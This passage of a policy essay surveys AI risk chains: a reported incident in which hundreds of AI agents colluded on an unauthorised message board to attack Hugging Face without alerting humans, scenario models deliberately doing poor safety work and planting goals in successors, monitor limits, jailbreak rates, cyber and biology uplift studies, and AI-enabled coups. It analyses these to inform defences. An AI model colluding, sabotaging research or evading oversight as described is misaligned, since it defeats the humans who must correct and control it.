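The cooperation fits Barak's case for AI monitors much less well. That case relies on models with different instructions not joining forces, but here hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were acting outside their instructions, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

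Some of the agents' cooperation may have been a misunderstanding of the kind Barak describes. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. But a monitor with the same training might misunderstand in the same way.

The incident also shows that the harm from bounded misalignment need not be small. The term describes where a failure starts and puts no limit on how far an agent will go or how many others it will recruit. If an attack on another company counts as related to a test because it might help an agent pass, then almost anything could count, including seizing a data centre to get more computing power.

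The investigation came closer to testing whether monitors collude than the attack did, since none of the attacking agents was acting as a monitor. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents involved. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule it out. They did find that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. A monitor like this could miss a serious problem without colluding.

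The warning signs that Barak hoped for did appear, but OpenAI didn't make good use of them. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails it uses on public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, but if it is true, AI monitoring may work fairly well when a company turns it on.

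### Where each defence breaks the chain

Alignment research could stop a model from acquiring the wrong goals, which would end all three stories early. It could also stop those goals from passing to a successor, but not if the suspect model does the research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the few projects that might expose it. In the AI Futures Project's more hopeful "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The researchers catch misalignment as it emerges and then solve the technical problem, but a small committee is left with enormous power.

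Monitoring throughout training is meant to catch a bad goal after it appears and before the model becomes good at hiding it. This is the best hope against Sable, which manipulates its training before it escapes. A company that waits until training is finished may be testing a model that has already learned to look safe. But monitoring can backfire if the company trains away each symptom it finds, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4, because it then loses its evidence. A company should therefore keep a record of early versions and decide in advance what would make it stop a training run.

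Outside evaluators can help when leaders see evidence and explain it away. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee members would lose power if they slowed down, and an evaluator with no stake in the race might judge the same evidence differently. For this to work, the evaluator must see models while only the company is using them. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so in May 2027 the institute still doesn't know about Agent-3. Britain gets limited access to that model in August, a month before Agent-4 arrives.

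Real evaluators have some of the same difficulty. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and had the right to redact confidential information. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, which might use up OpenBrain's entire two-month lead.

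Slower deployment inside laboratories keeps a suspect model from building its successor. The safety team at OpenBrain asks for this when it proposes a return to Agent-3, and in Take-Off it would keep the leading system away from critical infrastructure. It would not help against Sable once copies had escaped. It also puts any company that does it alone at a disadvantage, which is why a wider pause comes up so often.

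Withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe. Agent-4 is still an internal model when the committee votes, and it causes harm by designing Agent-5. Barak considers internal and national-security uses the riskiest, because closed settings make silent failures more likely. He argues that if a model is reliable enough to train its successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough to release. It follows that a developer that can't make a model safe enough to release shouldn't let it train the next one.

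## Cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI

A perfectly obedient AI system can still cause a disaster if its user wants one. The severity of the threat depends mostly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons. A cyberattacker needs little beyond knowledge and a computer, and AI can supply much of the knowledge. Someone who wants to start an epidemic also has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without anyone noticing, and a chatbot can't do those things.

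### Why software is insecure, and how AI could help

Companies make money from new features and very little from security. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, so TeX now has almost no bugs. Few companies could sell a product that got only bug fixes. Even good software becomes insecure if nobody maintains it, as happens in the hospital story. People also make mistakes, such as missing one wrong letter in a web address.

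Barak expects AI to reduce all of these problems. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. AI could eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that a large, widely used program does what it should, and AI agents could handle the updates.

Human error is a harder case, because AI systems can be tricked too, for example by instructions hidden in a document that an agent will read. Barak thinks people and AI systems fall for different tricks, so combining them could be more secure than relying on either alone. This is plausible if both have to approve an action, but if either can act alone, an attacker only has to fool one.

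He also argues that defenders could win by having more computing power, since a much more intelligent player can predict its opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent doesn't know about. But a cloud company's computing power doesn't protect a hospital unless somebody uses some of it to defend the hospital.

All of this is about the long run, but in the hospital story the attackers adopt AI first. A gang can try a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to choose a supplier and check that an update won't disable equipment its patients need.

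### What AI can do to a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, which no model had completed before. Both networks were undefended, and the models started with access to them.

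AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length.

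AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

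The result has large caveats. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

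There is some evidence that AI is improving faster at breaking into systems than at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives the model 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% for evasion, up from 51%. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The slower progress in evasion is moderately good news for organisations that watch their networks closely, but many hospitals don't do this.

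These tests measure only attack, not what would happen if the network's owner had used the same model first. At $168 a run, even a small hospital could afford to look for ways into its own network. Closing them would take much longer to become affordable, because it requires skilled staff and perhaps new equipment to replace machines that nobody can update.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

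A developer can refuse to help criminals and ban those it catches. Neither measure works once criminals can use an equally capable open-weight model, so defenders need to know how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as a given open model and comparing their release dates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matches closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks.

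The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index of cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applies it to the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also collects estimates for general ability.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
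| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag doesn't seem to be consistently growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate for cyber fell, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly. For cyber, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable planning range.

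The lag and AISI's doubling time together give a rough estimate of the defender's advantage. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can. This lead is useful only to defenders who have access to the closed model and use it.

An average lag can hide sudden jumps. In July, AISI didn't know whether open models would soon match the large advance Mythos Preview had made in April. Also in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well below the best cyber models. GLM-5.3 was out by September.

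### What five months bought

Anthropic had foreseen this in April and released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 similarly good at building complete attacks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

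Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But its figure of five months is close to what AISI and Epoch AI found, neither of which sells models.

The head start was clearly useful, but finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. The software's developer has to write and distribute a fix, and then every user has to install it. A hospital that updates its systems twice a year could still be running the vulnerable version when the open model is released.

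Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users can't install a fix until it is released, so software developers have to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and releasing it. If they don't, using AI to find more flaws could leave users less safe for a while.

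### Open Frontier: severe misuse without rapid progress

Slower AI progress might not reduce misuse. In "Open Frontier", the second of the British scenarios, progress slows after 2028, as it does in "Slow Burn". The Government Office for Science gives both scenarios 1 out of 5 for capability, but it gives Slow Burn a 4 for security and Open Frontier a 2.

In both scenarios, AI in 2030 is better than human experts at cybersecurity. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up, because AI helps them find and fix vulnerabilities and write new software with far fewer bugs. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Criminals and governments attack often, and some attacks disrupt critical infrastructure.

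A slowdown in frontier AI development could make misuse worse for a time, because open models would have less catching up to do. Defenders would also benefit, since they would face fewer new kinds of attack and could use the same cheap models. The net effect would depend on how quickly ordinary organisations used AI to defend themselves.

Slow Burn has the lowest adoption score of the five scenarios, and its organisations often give AI little access or autonomy, especially in sensitive areas such as healthcare. This is a weak point in the scenario, because it is not obvious why hospitals would keep pace with attackers if they won't let an AI agent touch their systems. The Office may be thinking of large software companies, which could fix many flaws at the source. A health ministry should still check whether its hospitals would keep pace before it treats Slow Burn as the safe case.

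In Open Frontier, Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese models, so a plan that relies on developers refusing dangerous requests would fail. The Office writes much less about biology, only that malicious actors could use open models' scientific abilities to cause serious harm, so a planner who wants to test her defences against an epidemic has to write her own scenario.

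### What limits a biological attack

Criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks all the time, but attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare. Barak attributes the difference to the physical work these weapons require. He thinks that, among these, knowledge matters most for biological weapons, because many potential attackers may be able to get the equipment and materials. Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders is less clear to him for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

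The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together represented the skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

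The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

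They then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That interval means that if 7 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, between 5 and 16 would succeed with AI. A government would worry much more about 16 than about 5, but it can't learn from the trial which to expect. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

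Other details suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also learned about six days sooner how to keep cells alive. But the models often made mistakes on the more technical work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. People are also getting better at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, an obvious thing to try when an experiment goes wrong.

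The trial also tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would need to acquire in secret, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. This makes a real attack harder than the trial. But the trial excluded people with much laboratory experience, and AI could help them more because they can recognise a wrong answer.

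Novices get much more help from AI with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Accuracy on computer tasks and success at a laboratory bench are different measures, so 4.16 is not directly comparable with 1.4. Still, the two studies support Barak's view that practical work holds attackers back even when AI supplies the knowledge.

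Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Governments would learn more from repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and several times as many people than from another set of written tests.

### What each defence buys

The most useful defences work regardless of which AI model an attacker has. Several also protect against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so a government that paid for them wouldn't have wasted its money if the AI scenario never happened.

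| Defence | What it buys | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patching help for small institutions | Fewer known flaws for attackers to use | Some old equipment can't take updates |
| Tested backups and practice without computers | A shorter and less deadly disruption | Doesn't prevent the attack |
| Screening of DNA orders | A chance to stop an attacker at the materials stage | Attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen |
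| Early detection of outbreaks | More time to respond while few people are ill | Useless unless somebody acts on the alarm |
| Protective equipment | Fewer infections before a vaccine exists | Someone must stockpile it beforehand |
| Rapid vaccines | Lasting protection | Development and manufacture take time |
| Restrictions on AI models | A few months' delay | Open-weight models catch up |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't maintain them. A hospital that depends on an old scanner can't take it offline unless someone pays for a new one. Help with patching therefore has to give small institutions money and staff as well as software.

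Screening DNA orders can make it harder to get the physical materials for a biological attack. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it, and these companies can check whether an order looks like part of a dangerous organism. Because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, getting the last few companies to screen orders may matter more than improving the checks at the rest.

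Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If the number of infections doubles every five days, a health service that notices the outbreak 15 days sooner starts its response three doublings earlier, when there are an eighth as many infections. Protective equipment can then slow the spread before anyone has a vaccine.

Refusals by AI models are a weaker barrier than they look because an attacker can try many times. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance may differ, because attempts aren't independent and a company that monitors its users can ban someone who keeps trying.

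Barak therefore sees restrictions on biological advice as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences. If the restrictions on closed models work, the time gained is the lag before open-weight models catch up. The cyber figure for that lag may not apply to biology, since AISI says that its results don't carry over to other capabilities. Epoch AI's figure of four months for general ability is a rough substitute.

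Suppose a health ministry needs 36 months to build up outbreak detection and vaccine production. It expects the first closed model that could guide an amateur through an attack in 18 months, and an equally good open model 4 months later. It expects an attacker to need another 6 months for the physical work. That gives the ministry 28 months, so it will be 8 months late even if it starts today. If the closed model had no restrictions to keep attackers from using it, they wouldn't have to wait for the open one, and the ministry would be 12 months late. If the ministry waits until the closed model appears, it will have 10 months to do 36 months of work.

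## Concentrated power and the loss of paid work

Restricting the best AI models to a few trusted groups gives society more time to prepare defenses against terrorists, but whoever controls those models could use them to take over a democracy. People could also lose their influence without a takeover, if AI does so much of the work that employers and governments stop depending on human workers. Either an abuse of power or a series of ordinary business decisions could therefore leave most people with little say in how their country is run.

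### Fewer people who can say no

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process paperwork, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If a plan needs 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 10 people, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real conspirators choose people they trust and one refusal can encourage others, but needing fewer people clearly helps the conspirators.

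In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak gives the example of a president who wants the IRS, the American tax authority, to pursue his opponents. The president has to rely on staff who might leak the order or quit. Barak imagines replacing them with a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" that wouldn't leak or quit.

Those agents might not be breaking the law. Barak points out that the laws restraining governments were not written for AI that can identify people in anonymous data, watch a whole population or make high-stakes decisions automatically. Some of those laws have probably worked partly because mass surveillance needed many staff. He also worries that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. If an agency makes a million decisions a day, a court that takes months to hear a case can review very few of them.

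*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three routes to a takeover:

- A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He already has the authority to give orders, so this could look like ordinary modernisation until he gives an illegal one.
- Someone senior at an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to her. The model passes its safety tests, the armed forces deploy it in their equipment, and it later acts on her behalf.
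- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy. The group uses it to gain more and more power until nobody can stop it.

The secret loyalty resembles what Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it builds its own interests into its successor, except that here a person inserts the goal. Research on detecting hidden goals should help against both. All three routes require AI that can replace skilled people with very little supervision, and no one is known to have used any of them. The argument for the political chain rests on how past coups worked.

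### Citrini's crisis of 2028

CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) gives a much more detailed story of the economic chain. The financial research firm wrote the scenario as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak. The scenario alarmed the real stock market, as Krugman describes in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*.

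The trouble begins with business software. In late 2025, AI agents become good enough at programming that a competent developer can copy the core of a commercial product within weeks. This possibility alone gives customers bargaining power. One buyer, whose supplier expected to raise its price by 5%, gets a 30% discount after mentioning that he could replace the product. Software companies also charge by the user, so when a client cuts 15% of its staff, it cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

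By early 2027, AI agents are doing people's shopping too. They compare every price and never renew a subscription out of habit, which ruins companies that depended on customers being too busy to look elsewhere. Insurers lose the extra money they made from people who didn't shop around. The agents also find ways to avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments.

In Citrini's scenario, office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones, which pushes down wages for the people already doing them. A product manager who earned $180,000 searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. White-collar workers account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending in the story, so shops and restaurants soon have fewer customers. Companies that lose sales cut more staff and buy more AI. Software companies begin to default on their debts in mid-2027, the market crashes that November, and lenders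 start to wonder whether people with good credit records will keep paying their mortgages.

An ordinary recession tends to correct itself. When builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall and building eventually resumes. CitriniResearch says this crisis has "no natural brake", because a fall in sales gives companies another reason to replace workers. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so AI companies can keep growing even as their customers shrink.

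### Where the wages go

The weakest step in the argument is from lost wages to a shortage of spending. The machines' owners can buy discretionary goods even if, as Citrini jokes, the machines buy none. The company in the example has stopped paying $30 million in wages. Half of that now goes to its AI suppliers, who spend it on chips, electricity and buildings, and if sales hold up, the other half goes to its shareholders. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money save more of it than the workers did, and nobody borrows those savings to invest. That could happen, since rich people save a larger share of their income. But a fall in spending needs its own explanation, and a central bank or government would have time to respond.

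Critics attacked the scenario on similar grounds. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm saw the real crisis as ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* is a companion story with the same premise and the opposite ending. Both endings can be internally consistent because so much depends on this one link.

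Even the scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science differ on how job losses affect economic growth. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment rises to recession-era levels, and weak consumer demand cancels almost all the growth expected from AI. In "Take-Off", even more people lose their jobs, but the economy grows quickly because the people who gain from AI buy luxury goods and invest heavily.

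Much of the difference seems to depend on who gets the profits and where they spend them. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the world's leading AI, and Britain rents much of its computing power from the rest of Europe, so the profits go abroad. Citrini describes a similar problem in India, which exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year. When American clients replace Indian programmers with AI, India loses the income that paid for its imports, and the rupee falls 18% in four months. The chain is therefore more convincing for countries that buy AI from abroad than for the United States, where Citrini is mostly set.

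Capable AI doesn't have to cause mass unemployment either. "Augmented Growth" has the same capability score as "Transformation Economy", but its unemployment rate stays stable. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, law and custom keep people involved in most tasks, and a shortage of computing power slows automation. In "Transformation Economy", most firms automate whatever remote workers can do, and only half of the people they replace find another job. A government that prefers "Augmented Growth" has to influence how employers use AI, and it could start before anyone knows how capable AI will be in 2030.

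### The evidence from the labour market

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, who treat young workers as an early warning. Their August 2026 update finds no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

AI may not be the whole reason. The jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home, and companies may have stopped hiring beginners because it is hard to train someone the team rarely meets. Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by comparing exposed jobs that are done remotely with exposed jobs that aren't. They can also check when the gap opened. Remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so if the gap opened between those dates, AI probably didn't start it.

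Studies that find no rise in graduate unemployment don't show whether graduates are taking worse jobs. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café is still employed, so the unemployment rate can stay flat while the better jobs disappear. Earnings and the kind of work graduates find would be better measures of that loss. A flat rate does count against a shock as large and sudden as the one Citrini describes, because after such a shock there wouldn't be enough other jobs for everyone who needed one.

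AI adoption is growing, but not at a pace that would transform the economy by 2028. US Census Bureau figures, discussed in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, about a third of firms would use AI by mid-2028. The figures may understate the effect on jobs, because a bank and a bakery each count as one firm. They may also overstate it, because a firm that uses AI to write its advertisements counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department.

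The beginning of the economic chain has some support, because firms are adopting AI and some young people are having more trouble starting their careers. There is no evidence yet for the next step, in which experienced workers lose their jobs across many industries. The later steps, from weak demand to lost bargaining power, depend on displacement that has not happened, so nobody can test them on present data. A labour ministry should watch the pay and hiring of workers in their thirties and forties, because in Transformation Economy, demand for experienced experts holds up even after entry-level hiring has collapsed.

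### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, connects the economic chain to the political one. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even without a hostile AI system, a planned coup or a single breakthrough. Companies, governments and consumers would turn to AI because it was cheaper or better, and human influence over the whole system would shrink with each decision.

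The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies pay attention to workers because they need labour, and to customers because they need sales. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can supply most of this, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. They also influence each other. A company that earns more from AI can lobby for rules that favour AI, and those rules make it harder for a competitor that employs people to survive.

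Transformation Economy contains a mild version, in which managers still approve the important decisions but override AI less and less often. The Government Office for Science adds that even if AI systems stay secure, people will probably lose more power as they delegate more decisions. Each manager may be making a sensible choice, since checking everything takes time and the AI is usually right.

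*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws this kind of scenario as a flowchart, in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in the chain, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can still live. It is hard to say who should stop, because nobody makes a decisive mistake, unlike in the loss-of-control stories where one committee vote might have prevented the disaster.

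*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they tend to assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a large assumption because those people could still protest, block new data centres and vote for politicians who promised to restrict AI. The scenario needs a reason why they wouldn't do this or why it wouldn't work.

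### Can voters prevent a permanent underclass?

One fear is that AI will make human labour worthless, so that anyone who isn't already rich has no way to become so. Many economists doubt that this could happen. Barak makes a political argument that if AI hurt most voters, the government would have to do something about it. He says few people in either American party support free markets whatever the consequences, and dislike of AI is one of the rare things that voters on both sides share. The policy would probably be better, though, if someone had prepared it in advance.

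Those who warn of gradual disempowerment reply that governments listen to people for reasons besides elections. Workers can strike, their taxes pay for the state, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI weakens all of these, people have only their votes, and a government that no longer needs its people has less reason to keep elections fair. Barak's claim applies only if democracy survives, and he treats its loss as a separate danger, while his opponents see an underclass as one way democracy could be lost.

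It is unclear whether votes alone would protect people whose work is no longer needed. Pensioners can't go on strike, but politicians in most democracies are very careful not to upset them, which suggests that votes can be enough. However, pensioners also own a lot of property and have children who work, which may explain some of their influence. Another imperfect comparison is with oil-producing countries, whose governments can live off oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Many are dictatorships, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. That is a reason to strengthen courts and elections before AI provides much of a government's income.

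The order in which people lose their jobs also matters. If employers mostly stop hiring beginners, the losers will be young people, who are a minority of voters and are less likely to vote. AI could then replace more senior workers so gradually that no election takes place just after most voters have lost something. A sudden crisis like Citrini's would be more painful, but it would give a majority the same complaint at the same time, while they still had some leverage. Barak's argument therefore applies better to sudden job losses than to gradual ones.

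It also works better for the United States than for Britain. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests and AI is the decisive issue in British politics, much as Barak would expect. But a new British government can't easily tax profits that two foreign companies make elsewhere, and its access to their best models may depend on staying on good terms with the US government.

### Should AI systems refuse?

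One way to prevent a coup is to build AI that won't take part. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, notes that people who grabbed power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

Barak shares the intention and wants AI systems to have good character, but he thinks a society that relies on this to prevent a takeover will fail. A model would need a lot of freedom to act on its own judgement, which he doesn't want to give it. He believes Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents about American mass surveillance was good for civil liberties, but he would not want an AI Snowden, because AI companies have no democratic mandate to build systems that decide which secrets to publish.

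He also doubts that the model would have enough information to refuse when it should. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but an AI system in a classified facility has only the information its users give it, and a small piece of a coup may look like routine work. Armed forces will want equipment that behaves predictably, so suppliers will face strong pressure to provide models that refuse less.

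Anthropic's approach is more cautious than the Snowden example suggests. Under the company's constitution, Claude should decline or raise its concerns, and for now should rule out unauthorised whistleblowing almost entirely. Refusing requires much less freedom than leaking, since a model that does nothing can't start a crisis by mistake. It could still fail a legitimate government in an emergency. Barak's point about classified work is harder to answer, because the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

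Copies of a model are also less independent of one another than human officials are. Among 300 officials, there is a good chance that somebody will object to an order, but 300 copies of one model given similar instructions may all refuse or all obey. A leader who can test the model in advance will find out which and, if it refuses, can rephrase the order or switch to another supplier.

Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. A model's narrow view and habit of following rules make it a poor moral hero but a good inspector. It can read every document, so officials can't hide a crime among thousands of boring files. The inspectorate can erase the model's memory afterwards, which might make it safe to show the model secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see.

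Inspectors need to report to someone who can act on their findings. If a president controls the courts and ignores the legislature, even a perfect report on his crimes won't stop him, but an AI system that refuses to carry out an illegal order might delay him. Inspection and refusal fail in different circumstances, so there is a good case for having both. Elected legislators could decide which orders government AI must refuse, which would answer much of Barak's objection to leaving that decision to a company.

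### Defences against each chain

Legal limits on government use of AI are the most direct defence against a leader who replaces his staff with AI systems loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues want rules that make AI systems follow the law rather than one person's orders, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's model has a secret loyalty, the others may not have it. These rules must be in place early, because a leader who already controls the systems has little reason to accept them.

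AI tools for courts, legislatures and the press help them keep up with an executive that uses AI. Barak wants ordinary citizens to have strong models too. Oversight bodies should get their tools from a different supplier than the executive does, since a model that is secretly loyal to the president's allies would be terrible for auditing the executive. A judge who gets last year's model while the government uses this year's is at a disadvantage, so restrictions on public access to the newest models should exempt oversight bodies.

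Transparency inside AI companies matters most for secret loyalties and exclusive access, because both can begin before anyone outside knows that a model exists. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and sharing new capabilities with several groups. Companies could also record who uses their strongest internal models and for what, so that an executive could not secretly use one for her own plans. Publishing the full record might help criminals, but companies could show it to outside auditors.

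None of this replaces anyone's wages. Barak expects that any large economic effect from AI would come with so much growth that governments could pay for a bigger safety net and still reduce their deficits. That depends on where the profits go. Suppose British companies replace 100 people who each earned £40,000 and paid a quarter of it in tax. As in Transformation Economy, half find other work. In this example, they earn £30,000 and pay a fifth of it in tax, and each of the others receives £10,000 in benefits.

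| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | £1,000,000 | £300,000 |
| Benefits paid | £0 | £500,000 |
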